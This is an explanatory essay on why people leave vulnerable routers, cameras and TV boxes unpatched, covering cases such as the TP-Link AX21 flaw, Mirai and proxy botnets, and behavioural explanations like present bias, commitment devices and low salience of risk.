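# Why people leave vulnerable connected devices unpatched

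## What happens to devices that are not updated

A connected device is a household product, other than a computer or phone, that connects to the internet, such as a router, camera, television box or smart plug. Firmware is the software that runs on the device itself, not the phone app that controls it. Like all software, firmware contains mistakes. Some of these are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider take control of the device or read its data. A manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability can publish an update, which is new firmware that fixes it. Patching a device means installing the update. Most updates are free, but manufacturers promise them only for a limited time, called the support period.

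The owner (the person in the household who could update, replace or unplug the device) often leaves the update uninstalled, sometimes for years. Owners also have updates to install more often than they used to, because homes have more connected devices. *Angriffsfläche im Smart-Home steigt auf 24 Geräte im Schnitt pro Haushalt* (Ladner, 2026) reports that the average home in data from the security company Bitdefender now has 24 internet-connected products, up from 22 a year earlier.

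### One router, from flaw to hijacking

The Archer AX21 is a home Wi-Fi router made by TP-Link. At Pwn2Own Toronto, a contest in which teams break into products for prizes, two teams got into the router through the same flaw, one from inside the home network and one from the internet side. *TP-Link WAN-side Vulnerability CVE-2023-1389 Added to the Mirai Botnet Arsenal* (Girnus, 2023) reports that TP-Link received the details after the contest and that the flaw was in the part of the firmware that handles language settings. The router expected a country code but did not check what it received, so an attacker could send a command instead and the router would run it (Trend Micro, *Mirai Botnet Exploits TP-Link Router Vulnerability*, 2023).

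TP-Link released the update on 14 March 2023. About five weeks later, in the week before 24 April, Girnus and colleagues saw the first attempts to use the flaw, on sensors in Eastern Europe. The attackers were adding AX21 routers to a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices that one operator controls. On 1 May, according to the GCVE database, the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that criminals are known to exploit.

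So owners had about five weeks to update, and what they had to do depended on whether they had an account with the manufacturer. TP-Link wrote in its *Official Statement on Archer AX21 Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2023-1389)* that it had pushed the new firmware to routers linked to a TP-Link cloud account and had put it on its website for everyone else. It also wrote that linked routers receive update notifications, which suggests that some of those owners still had to start the update themselves. An owner without an account had to find out about the flaw, look up the router's hardware version and download the right file.

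Attackers may now need less time than they did in 2023. Ciprian Istrate, a Bitdefender executive whom Ladner quotes, says criminals use AI to attack newly found vulnerabilities within hours, when it used to take them days. But Bitdefender sells the router protection that Istrate recommends in the same statement.

### What the hijackers want

The operator of a botnet can use it to flood a website or server, ordering every device to send traffic there until it can no longer answer genuine visitors. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, made this kind of attack famous. It took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, including routers, air-quality monitors and home surveillance cameras, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). In October 2016, Mirai devices flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of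 many large websites, and for part of a day many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix. Such attacks hurt the people who run the site and those who want to use it, and the owners of the infected devices are usually in neither group.

The original Mirai spread by guessing passwords, so it did not need an unpatched flaw. *IoT Security* (2018) describes how each infected device searched the internet for others that accepted Telnet, an old service for remote login, and tried usernames and passwords from a built-in list. A device was safe if Telnet was closed or its password was not on the list. Strictly speaking, the most famous case of neglected household devices was therefore a failure to change passwords (or a failure of manufacturers, who had chosen them). Updates became relevant later, after Mirai's code became public and copies multiplied. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023)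 monitored several variants at once and found that the most popular ones had very little in common by then. Some copies exploited vulnerabilities as well as guessing passwords, and the AX21 flaw was one of these vulnerabilities.

Ten years on, the Mirai malware family is still around. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malware files that the security company Zscaler saw in attacks on connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. The figure counts distinct files rather than infections, and Zscaler's customers are businesses, so it is weak evidence of how many homes have devices infected with Mirai.

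Hijackers also rent out the household's internet connection. In a residential proxy network, a paying customer sends traffic through somebody's home router, so websites see the home's internet address. This helps fraudsters because banks and shops trust a home address more than a rented server. SocksEscort, which American and European authorities shut down in March 2026, ran such a network on hijacked routers. According to the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026), its operators broke in through known vulnerabilities, targeted about 1,200 models from seven manufacturers, and had sold access to some 369,000 devices since 2020. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* gives the same figure but counts internet addresses, not devices. A home's address can change, so there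 may have been fewer routers. About 8,000 routers were on offer in February 2026.

The losses fell mostly on people other than the devices' owners. The U.S. Justice Department says a cryptocurrency customer in New York lost $1 million, a manufacturer in Pennsylvania lost $700,000, and current and former members of the US armed forces lost $100,000 through fraud on their store cards. SocksEscort took in $5.8 million, according to CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*. That is roughly $16 for each address it ever offered. Governments, or groups close to them, also use such networks. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups, some of them from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, use a single network called Ipidea, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

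A rented-out router does some harm to its owner, because other people's crimes appear to come from the owner's address and the rental software can let in more intruders. Krebs (2026) recalls in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the Kimwolf botnet, known for record-size traffic floods, infected millions of television boxes almost overnight by exploiting a weakness in proxy services to reach other devices on the same home networks.

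Spying harms a household more directly than other uses of hijacked devices, but there is less evidence that it happens through unpatched ones. The operators of XCPE, a botnet of television boxes, captured live screenshots and took account details, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), but those boxes were infected before anyone bought them. Two Hikvision cameras are among the twenty models that the FBI found most often in the SocksEscort case. The FBI describes the hijacked devices as relays for traffic and does not mention anyone watching the cameras' footage. It warns that malware on a router can spread to the computers behind it, but says it did not directly observe this with SocksEscort's malware.

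### How much of the danger has a known repair

If the companies that sell protection are right, nearly all attempts to exploit connected devices target flaws that already have fixes. Bitdefender and the router manufacturer Netgear publish a yearly report on home devices. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) reports that the October 2026 edition ranks known vulnerabilities with available patches as by far the biggest risk. The percentage people usually quote comes from the 2025 edition, which found that 99.4% of exploit attempts were aimed at flaws already known and fixed, according to *Connected home devices face a surge in cyberattacks* (BetaNews).

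Bitdefender (2025) drew on a large sample of 6.1 million homes and 58 million devices in the United States, Australia and Europe. But the company counted every attempt that its own product had blocked, including repeats. Trying an old flaw on millions of addresses takes an attacker almost no effort, so old flaws will dominate any such count whether or not they still work. Zscaler's sensors still detect attempts on a 13-year-old Linksys router flaw, probably from attackers scanning for any such routers still running. A security product is also likely to recognise a known attack more readily than a new one, which would push the percentage up further.

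The 2026 edition has the same limits. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* that about 90% of its attack events were automated scans for open services, and that the detections do not establish how many households were successfully broken into. Le Monde Informatique's *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (2026) makes a similar point about the ranking of devices. Televisions account for 22.7% of the vulnerabilities observed and smart plugs for 22.4%, but these shares do not give the chance that a particular television or plug will be compromised.

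Official evidence points the same way but gives no percentage. SocksEscort exploited known vulnerabilities, and the FBI writes that patches "may have been released for some" of them where the manufacturer still supported the device. That is a much weaker claim than the 99.4% figure. It is fair to conclude that attackers on home devices rely mainly on old, published flaws, but neither the FBI nor Bitdefender reports how many of the captured devices could have been patched by their owners.

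### Devices that no update would have saved

An AX21 owner who did not install the March 2023 update failed to patch. People often also say "failed to patch" in two other situations, where the owner had no update to install.

Some devices stay unpatched because their updates have stopped. According to Bitdefender figures cited by Pogorelec, household electronics stay in use for five to ten years, while security support may last two to four. A flaw found in year six stays open for as long as the device is plugged in. In other cases, a fix exists but never reaches the device. *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* (Amir, 2026) reports that the chip manufacturer Broadcom says it fixed a 16-year-old Wi-Fi flaw in 2018, but the fix did not reach the routers that contain its chips. A statistic on "known and fixed" flaws could well include this one, although no owner could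 have done anything about it.

Some devices are sold with a backdoor already in their firmware. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built a backdoor into its own firmware and sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and rented out their owners' internet connections. The malicious code passed Google's certification tests because it loaded only after the box had started for the first time. Deleting the program didn't help, because the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart, as IntelFusions describes. Owners couldn't rely on Videostrong for an update to remove the backdoor either, since Videostrong had put it there. Krebs reports that the same malware turned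 up in karaoke machines and telehealth devices, and that one researcher involved thinks 1.3 million is far too low.

The size of a botnet is a poor measure of how much owners neglect their devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimates the size of the proxy network NetNut at two million devices or more. NetNut grew by distributing software components for televisions and streaming boxes, so even an owner who installed every update could have had a device in the network.

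On some models, SocksEscort's malware replaced the firmware and silently disabled updates, so an owner who decided to patch after the infection could not. On others, a restart removed the malware, but in at least one case the operators quickly got back in through the same unpatched flaw.

### When updating pays

Whether an owner who leaves an update uninstalled is making a mistake depends on three quantities. Let *c* be what the update costs the owner, mostly in time and bother. Let *L* be the size of the harm that the owner would suffer from a hijacking, and *p* the amount by which the update lowers the probability of that harm. Updating pays the owner when

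*c* < *p* × *L*

*p* is the difference between the chance that a device is hijacked without the update and the chance with it. In an invented example, a router has a 3% chance of being hijacked over the rest of its life without the update and a 1% chance with it, so *p* is 0.02. If a hijacking would do the owner $200 of harm in money and trouble, the update is worth $4, and an owner who values the 15 minutes it takes at $5 is better off skipping it. If the harm were $300, the update would be worth $6, and the owner would be better off installing it.

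The real values of *c*, *p* and *L* are hard to find. The FBI notes that updating many home routers means opening the administration panel or loading the new firmware by hand, whereas *c* is close to zero for a router that updates itself. Once the support period is over, the owner must choose between keeping the device and replacing it, and *c* includes the price of a new one. *p* cannot be calculated from counts of blocked attacks, but the SocksEscort case gives a rough idea of scale. In February 2026 the service offered 2,500 routers in the United States, which has some 130 million households, or about one router for every 50,000 households. The chance of being compromised by any criminal network over several years must be higher, because this figure covers one network at one moment. *L* covers only the owner's losses, so for someone whose router carried the thief's traffic, it excludes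 the million dollars stolen in New York.

Five competing explanations for why owners do not update differ on whether, and how, this comparison goes wrong. Present bias means owners think the update is worth the effort but keep postponing it, because the effort comes today and the protection later. Low salience means they underestimate *p* or *L*, because the harm is hard to picture and they have rarely experienced it. Unawareness means they never make the comparison, because they do not know about the flaw, the harm or the update. Rational neglect means they make the comparison roughly correctly, and updating is not worth the effort to them because most of the harm falls on other people. Inability means they would update if they could, but the device, the instructions or the manufacturer leaves them no workable way to do it.

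## Present bias: the effort is now and the protection comes later

Updating a router takes time now, and the reward is a lower chance of trouble over the next few years. People are inconsistent about such trade-offs. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with an unpleasant job. On 1 February, almost everyone would rather plan to do seven hours of it on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people put it off and accept the extra hour. Their preference changes only because the job is closer. This tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits is called present bias.

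### Two formulas for the bias

Ordinary impatience cannot produce the switch. Economists usually assume that each day of delay shrinks a cost or benefit by the same percentage. The two weeks between 1 and 15 April then matter as much in February as they do in April, and nobody changes their mind. Psychologists who studied animals and later people found that a different curve, a hyperbola, fits actual choices better:

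*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*A* is the size of the reward or burden, *D* is the delay, and *V* is how large the reward or burden seems today. *k* varies from person to person, and a higher *k* makes rewards and burdens shrink faster with delay. Someone with a *k* of 0.02 per day would make the switch in the example. On 1 February, the seven hours are 59 days away and seem like 7 / (1 + 0.02 × 59) = 3.21 hours. The eight hours are 73 days away and seem like 3.25, so the earlier date seems slightly better. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full, but the eight hours seem like 8 / (1 + 0.02 × 14) = 6.25, so the later date seems better.

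The hyperbola is awkward in longer calculations. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) replaced it with a simpler rule, which Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Whatever happens today counts in full. Everything later is multiplied once by β, a number between 0 and 1, and again by δ for each period of waiting, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on. β represents the bias towards now, and δ represents ordinary patience. Over a few days or weeks, δ is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference, so everything later than today is simply multiplied by β.

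### A ten-minute update

Suppose an update takes 10 minutes, and each day without it brings an expected loss of 0.5 minutes, which is the harm of a hijacking, converted into minutes of the owner's time, multiplied by the chance that it happens that day. An unbiased owner updates today, because the total is 10 minutes if they update today and 10.5 if they wait until tomorrow.

An owner with a β of 0.7 also counts updating today as 10 minutes, but counts tomorrow's 10.5 minutes as only 0.7 × 10.5 = 7.35, and so postpones. The numbers are the same the next day, so the owner postpones again, each time sincerely planning to update tomorrow. After 100 days, the delay has added 50 minutes of expected harm, and the owner still has to do the 10-minute update.

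Even a weak bias is enough to make this owner postpone, because he does so whenever β × 10.5 is less than 10, which means any β below about 0.95. O'Donoghue and Rabin show more generally that when the effort comes first, even a tiny bias can leave people much worse off if they do not foresee it. They call such people naive. Sophisticated people have the same bias but know that they will still have it tomorrow.

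A sophisticated owner will not wait forever. This owner knows that "tomorrow" may turn out to be a much later day, and asks how long a wait would still seem better than updating now. Waiting *d* days seems better as long as

0.7 × (10 + 0.5*d*) < 10

The left side is 9.8 for a wait of 8 days and 10.15 for 9 days, so the owner will wait 8 days at most. Suppose a relative is coming on day 30 and will insist that the owner install the update. From day 22 onwards, the owner would rather wait for the relative. On day 21 the wait would be 9 days, which is too long, so the owner would update that day. Knowing this, the owner would also refuse to wait from day 12 to day 21, and likewise from day 3 to day 12. So a sophisticated owner who hears of the update on day 1 installs it on day 3, while a naive owner puts it off until day 30.

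Half a minute a day is high, since it adds up to three hours a year. In the previous section's invented example, an update was worth $6 to a router's owner and took $5 worth of time. If the router has three years of use left, delaying the update by a day costs the owner about half a cent, the value of one second of their time. With so little at stake each day, the slightest present bias leads to postponement, but so does anything else that makes today a little inconvenient.

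### Why people say they will and then don't

O'Donoghue and Rabin were thinking of matters such as saving and addiction. In *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Acquisti and Grossklags (2003) applied the idea to information security, where people said in surveys that they were worried and willing to act, but very few did so in experiments. Acquisti (2004) modeled that gap formally in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*.

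When a survey asks an owner whether they would protect themselves at some later time, both the effort and the protection lie in the future, so both are multiplied by β. With a β of 0.7, the $5 of effort counts for $3.50 and the $6 of protection counts for $4.20, so the owner sincerely answers that they would update. When the time comes, the effort counts for the full $5 and the protection still counts for $4.20, so the owner doesn't update, even though they have learned nothing new about the risk.

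Acquisti also gives an example, with invented figures, in which waiting gets more expensive. Protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Someone who goes without it faces an expected loss of 7 in the second period, 9 in the third or 15 in the fourth. An unbiased person pays 5 immediately. A naive person with a β of 0.5 halves future losses, so they compare 5 with 3.5, then 6 with 4.5, then 8 with 7.5. They postpone each time and end up facing the loss of 15. A sophisticated person expects to keep postponing and so pays 6 in the second period, which is better than the naive person's result but still later than it should be.

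Everybody in this example knows the risks, and Acquisti concludes that more information alone would not make people protect themselves. If that is right, warnings and labels will achieve less than hoped, even when owners understand them. Acquisti also concludes that surveys alone cannot test the theory, because people answer them before they have to make the effort. A proper test would have to follow the same people over time.

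### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement people make now so that they are more likely to act later. Laibson's example is agreeing to give a seminar to make oneself write the paper. For an update, the arrangement could be as simple as booking a time to install it.

In the ten-minute example, the biased owner is happy to book the update for tomorrow, because tomorrow's effort counts for only 7.35 minutes today. If the booking holds, the owner loses one day, or half a minute of expected harm, instead of 50 minutes or more. But if the owner can cancel with one click tomorrow, they will compare 10 minutes with 7.35 again, and the booking will achieve nothing. To prevent this, cancelling has to cause more than 2.65 minutes' worth of trouble, the difference between the two numbers. The device could also install the update at night without the owner's help, leaving no effort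 to postpone. Fully automatic updates do this every time.

O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers treat commitment devices as a "smoking gun" for present bias, because an unbiased person has no reason to restrict their own future choices, let alone pay to do so. A naive person wouldn't look for a commitment device either, because they expect to do the job tomorrow anyway. But they might still press a button marked "tomorrow" if the update message had one, and scheduling the update that way would help them as much as anyone else.

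### Would people book an update?

In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Frik, Malkin and colleagues (2019) tested such buttons in two hypothetical studies. Computer users imagined a message on their computer and said how they would respond.

In the first study, 300 people imagined a message encouraging them to switch on automatic updates. One group could only switch them on or ignore the message. A second group could also set them to switch on in a week, and a third group could ask for a reminder in a week. Among people who did not have automatic updates in real life, the option of a delayed switch-on cut the share who ignored the message from 90.9% to 79.2%. This effect is small and comes from few people, since only about 140 participants across the three groups lacked automatic updates. The 12.5% who chose the delayed switch-on were about six people. The reminder option worked much better. Half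 of those offered a reminder asked for one, and only about a third ignored the message.

The other participants already had automatic updates and had to imagine that they didn't. Of those who could commit, 26.2% did. The share who would switch updates on immediately fell from 71.4% to 54.8%, while the share who ignored the message fell only from 28.6% to 19%. An option to delay can therefore also delay people who would otherwise have acted immediately.

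The second study had 734 participants, all Windows or Mac users. 
In it, 302 people imagined a message about a security update that they would have to install themselves, and the rest imagined one about backups or two-step login. Unlike in the first study, people who wanted to wait could choose their own time. The table shows the share who would have clicked "Don't ask me again" on the update message.

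| | No option to delay | "Remind me later" | "Pick a time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| Mac | 60% | 15% | 34% |

Booking a time also cut refusals of two-step login from 70% to 29% among Windows users. It had no clear effect on refusals among Mac users, or on anyone's willingness to set up backups. Frik and colleagues suggest that people had other doubts about the backup tool. Some thought they had nothing worth backing up, and one said the message looked like an advertisement.

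These numbers probably exaggerate how much the extra buttons would achieve. People without an option to delay had to choose between installing the update now and never hearing about it again. Someone who wanted to install it after dinner had no way to say so, and may have clicked "Don't ask me again" for that reason. Part of the fall in refusals therefore comes from letting these people say that they want to install the update later. Frik and colleagues also assume that everyone who schedules an update will get it, which is true only if the computer installs it at the scheduled time without giving the person another chance to cancel.

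### Do they keep their promises?

Peer, Frik and colleagues (2024), in *Protect Me Tomorrow*, checked what people did afterwards, though with compromised passwords rather than updates. In a series of online experiments with more than 3,000 people, considerably more were willing to change their password eventually when they had the option to delay. Unlike in the earlier study, this option did not lower the share who chose to do it immediately. Most of the people who promised to change their password later, or asked for a reminder, then changed it, and reminding people of their promise raised the share further.

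The people who chose to make a promise may already have been keener than average. In *Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) found that having reused a breached password elsewhere mattered for whether people intended to act, while a more proactive attitude to security in general mattered for whether they did. Still, offering the delay led to more password changes overall, which matters more than how many promises people kept.

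Most of the people who promised did not postpone again. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which the naive owner in the ten-minute example would have made the promise and then postponed again. Their bias may have been weak, the promise may have made it uncomfortable to postpone again, or they may only have been waiting for a better moment.

### Do impatient people protect themselves less?

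Søgnen, Szekeres and Snekkenes, in *Implementation of Information Security Controls Now or Later* (2024), found no link between present bias and worse security among 135 employees of three Norwegian organisations. We would expect such a link if present bias stops people from protecting themselves.

They estimated each person's *k* in three ways, each time from 21 choices between a sooner and a later option. The first set was about money, for example 317 kroner tonight or 899 kroner in 14 days. Someone who finds these equally attractive has a *k* of (899/317 − 1) / 14, or about 0.13 per day. The second set was about time lost to security work, for example 21 minutes now or 60 minutes in 14 days. The third was about protection from cyberattacks, for example from 42 attacks immediately or from 50 after an hour's delay. The employees also reported whether and when they had adopted five security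 measures: two-step login, a screen lock, a password manager, automatic updates and checking the sender's address on emails.

None of the three estimates predicted the employees' total score on the five measures. A six-question test of attitudes to security did, accounting for about 22% of the variation in scores (adjusted R² = 0.22). Automatic updates are the closest of the five measures to patching, and their correlations with the three estimates were practically zero (−0.03, 0.07 and 0.09). The one exception was that employees who were more impatient about money were slightly less likely to have a screen lock (−0.25), but a single weak result among fifteen correlations may well be luck.

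The sample may explain part of this, since over half of the employees (53.3%) worked in IT or information security. Søgnen and colleagues also had to rely on self-reports, and most people reported having had most of the measures for years. Two of the organisations later said they had switched on most of the measures for all staff by default, and an employee's impatience can hardly affect a screen lock that the employer set up. These defaults do not explain the whole result, however, because employees decided for themselves whether to use password managers and check senders' addresses, and the three estimates predicted these behaviours no better, with no correlation above 0.11.

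A bigger problem is that the questions may not have measured present bias at all. Present bias concerns when people feel effort or enjoyment, and someone who takes 317 kroner tonight may not spend them for weeks. *k* also mixes general impatience with the special weight on today that β represents. And respondents who choose "21 minutes now" in a questionnaire don't have to do the 21 minutes of work, so they feel no immediate burden. Acquisti makes this objection to surveys, and it may explain why most employees said they would rather get the shorter job over with now, which is the opposite of procrastination. Søgnen and colleagues reused the scoring from the money questions, which gives these employees a high *k*, although under the formula someone who discounts future burdens heavily would put them off.

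The comparison also favoured attitudes, because people who think of themselves as careful are likely to report careful behaviour whatever they really do. The study is therefore decent evidence that a standard impatience questionnaire won't identify the people who neglect security, but much weaker evidence that present bias plays no part in that neglect.

A University of Bristol survey asked 633 UK adults aged 18 to 79 about connected devices, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Participants read scenarios about choosing, setting up, maintaining and getting rid of smart lights and smart locks, and said how far they would behave in the same way. People who felt more vulnerable to technology, and people who thought they were good at using it, gave more secure answers. The role of risk-taking and impulsivity was "less clear". This doesn't support the present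 bias explanation, but it doesn't weaken it much either, because impulsivity is a different trait. An impulsive person may buy a camera without checking its support period, but may also install an update as soon as a message appears. Like the Norwegian survey, this one is limited because it measured what people said they would do.

### Other reasons to postpone

People delay updates, as present bias predicts, even in laboratory games where updating immediately is the best strategy. But owners can delay for other reasons, two of which involve no bias.

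One reason to delay is that now really is a bad time. Suppose the ten-minute update would be only six minutes' worth of trouble this evening, when nobody needs the internet. An unbiased owner will wait, because the four minutes saved far outweigh a few hours' delay. Many of the answers Frik and colleagues collected sound like this. When people explained why they would delay the update, 83% gave inconvenient timing as the reason. "Evening" was the second most popular time, and about a third of those who wanted to wait named a condition, such as being finished with the computer for the day.

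Frik and colleagues regard this as present bias, since people put the task in front of them ahead of their future security. But doing so is also sensible when that task is urgent and the update is not. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether people installed the update that evening or put it off again, and the study ended before then. The most common answer was "tomorrow", which could come from a naive procrastinator or from someone with no particular time in mind.

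The other reason is forgetting. An owner who has a one-in-ten chance each evening of remembering to install an update will take ten days on average. Some participants who had no option to delay said they would install the update immediately because they would otherwise forget. They were planning around their forgetfulness, much as the sophisticated people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model plan around their present bias.

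Reminders help to tell forgetting from present bias. A reminder should help a lot if the owner forgot the update, but not at all for the biased owner in the ten-minute example, who has thought about it every day and will again compare 10 with 7.35. In the password experiments, reminders of an earlier promise led more people to act, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem. This evidence isn't conclusive, because reminding people of a promise also makes it more embarrassing to break. A useful comparison would be a reminder that did not mention the promise.

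The strongest evidence for present bias would be owners who pay to commit themselves to updating, for example with a deposit that they lose if they don't install the update by Friday. An owner who is merely busy has no use for such a deposit, and a forgetful one would do better with a free reminder. The bookings that Frik and colleagues offered were free, and busy or forgetful people would want them too, so choosing one is not conclusive evidence of present bias. Another good test would be to ask owners on Monday whether they will update on Thursday, then ask them again on Thursday at a time they had said would be convenient.

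Unlike computers, many routers and cameras have no screen to show an update message, and this matters for all three explanations. A computer shows the message on the screen the person is using, which interrupts them but also reminds them. The owner of an Archer AX21 without a TP-Link account had to look for the new firmware and had no button to install it that night. Finding the right file and the router's password takes more effort than clicking "install", so a present-biased owner has more to put off. Without a message, a forgetful owner may never think of the update again. If an owner has never heard of the update, procrastination cannot explain why the device is unpatched.

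## Salience: harms that are hard to picture and seldom met

An owner can know about an update, have time to install it, and still not do so because the hijacking it would prevent doesn't seem real. Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind and how strongly a person feels it, regardless of how large the risk is. Unlike a kitchen fire, a router that a stranger is using for fraud isn't salient, because nobody at home sees anything happen.

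Psychologists have described several reasons why people may not take a real risk seriously, mostly while studying risks other than unpatched devices, such as floods, disease and climate change.

### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. In their best-known test of it, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "bake".

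This test is weaker than its fame suggests. By Tversky and Kahneman's count, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and all five that they tested were among those eight. Someone who assumed that consonants are usually more common as the first letter would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five, without trying to recall any words. Other studies in the paper don't have this problem. In one, 118 Israeli school pupils estimated how many different committees ten people could form. They thought there were far more possible committees of two than of eight. There are 45 of each, because every choice of two members leaves eight others, but small committees are easier to picture.

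People make similar errors when they judge dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* summarises a 1978 study in which people thought murder killed more people than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. One likely reason is that people hear more about murders than about suicides.

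Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems too unusual for examples to help, people try to imagine a story that leads to it. If no story comes to mind, they treat the event as nearly impossible. A silent hijacking is hard to judge by example or by story. An owner can't recall an example even if several neighbours have routers in a botnet, because the neighbours don't know it either. To imagine the story, the owner has to see why a criminal would want a home router. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar difficulty in chess, where players think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's and so expect too little of the opponent. An owner who says that nobody would bother with their camera may be making this mistake, thinking of what the camera films when a criminal may only want its internet connection.

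Availability can also make a risk seem larger. Drivers who pass an overturned car think for a while that accidents are more likely. If owners judge hijackings the same way, they should update their devices more after a botnet has been in the news, and stop once the story fades.

### Knowing about a risk without fearing it

An owner might also estimate the risk correctly and not worry about it. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, draws on work by Paul Slovic and on a 2001 review by George Loewenstein and colleagues to argue that people process risks in two ways at once. One is slow and deliberate and uses learned rules, such as those of probability. The other is fast and automatic, and produces feelings such as fear by connecting things that are similar or that happen close together. A person who gets food poisoning, for example, starts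 to dislike whatever they ate just before. When calculation and feeling conflict, Weber writes, feeling usually prevails, as in people with phobias who know that their fear is pointless.

Weber wrote about climate change, which many people consider serious without being alarmed by it. A device owner could likewise call hackers a serious problem in a survey and then ignore the update. Present bias explains this gap by timing, since the effort comes before the protection. If Weber is right, the gap could appear even when the two come at the same time, because the owner feels no fear that would prompt them to act.

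Weber reports two findings that show feelings affect how risky something seems. News about "mad cow disease" frightens people more than news about the same illness under its scientific names. Among business students in Chicago, feelings such as dread helped predict how risky financial, health and safety choices seemed, beyond what the possible outcomes and their probabilities predicted. Neither finding shows that frightened people protect themselves, and Weber thinks worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient.

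People learn to associate an action with a harm best when the harm follows quickly. If an owner skips an update in March and criminals take over the router in September, the owner does not connect the two events. Owners notice within minutes when an update breaks a favourite app, but they never see one stop a hijacking, so they may learn to dislike updates. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) found something similar when they interviewed non-expert Windows users for *Betrayed By Updates*. After a bad experience with one update, such as an unwelcome change to how a program looked, users often refused later ones, even if these were important for security.

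### Does distance make harm vague?

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, argue that people think more abstractly about something the further away it is in time, space, likelihood or social distance (whether it concerns them or other people). A hijacking is distant in all four ways. It may come next year, the hijacker is probably abroad, most of the losses fall on strangers, and it may not happen at all. An owner would then think vaguely about "online security" rather than about someone using the connection tonight to empty a bank account. The effort of updating, by contrast, is close and easy to picture.

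This account of why people neglect updates assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly, a claim that did badly in a large replication. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories for *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Participants imagined everyday activities as either close or distant, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. The table shows the effect of distance on the number of abstract choices, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means that distance made people think more concretely.

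| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | no direct counterpart | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct counterpart | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero. Out of 19 answers, people who imagined doing things next year averaged about a third of an abstract answer more than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The social result arose because the abstract descriptions also sounded more pleasant. Once Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the social effect disappeared and the effect size for time rose slightly, to 0.12.

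Hundreds of earlier experiments seemed to support the theory, but the typical one that tested this step had about 70 participants. A sample that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.7 but is far too small to detect one of 0.1. When experiments are this small and journals prefer positive results, published effects will be much too large on average.

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that some translations lost the meaning of the materials, and that the attempts to make activities seem distant were weak or confusing. Some of these objections fit the data poorly. Leaving out the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the estimates, and the effects did not differ noticeably between countries or languages, as they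 probably would have if bad translations had hidden them. But the defenders also report a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. Distance in time probably makes people think a little more abstractly, though much less than the original study suggested.

Calderon and colleagues did not test the second step, from abstract thinking to behaviour, and the evidence for it is mixed at best. In four large studies, *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no systematic effect of distance in time on how harshly people judged wrongdoing. Research on climate change is more relevant to updates because it also concerns protection against a remote harm. According to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, there is little evidence that making climate change seem closer is enough to make people act. Psychological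 distance is therefore the weakest explanation in this section. Owners may well find hijackings remote, but calling them remote adds little to saying that they are rare, come later and mostly hurt other people.

### It happens to other people

An owner may accept that criminals hijack many routers and still not expect their own to be hijacked. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American college students to compare their own chances of 42 good and bad events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, and later researchers have found it for many other risks.

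The meaning of the pattern is less certain, because most people can be below average when a few face most of the risk. Suppose that out of 100 homes, 90 have a 1% chance of a hijacking and the other ten, which are full of old cameras, have a 20% chance. The average is 2.9%, so 90 owners would be right to say their risk is below average. To show that owners are too optimistic, researchers would need to compare owners' expectations with the condition of their own devices.

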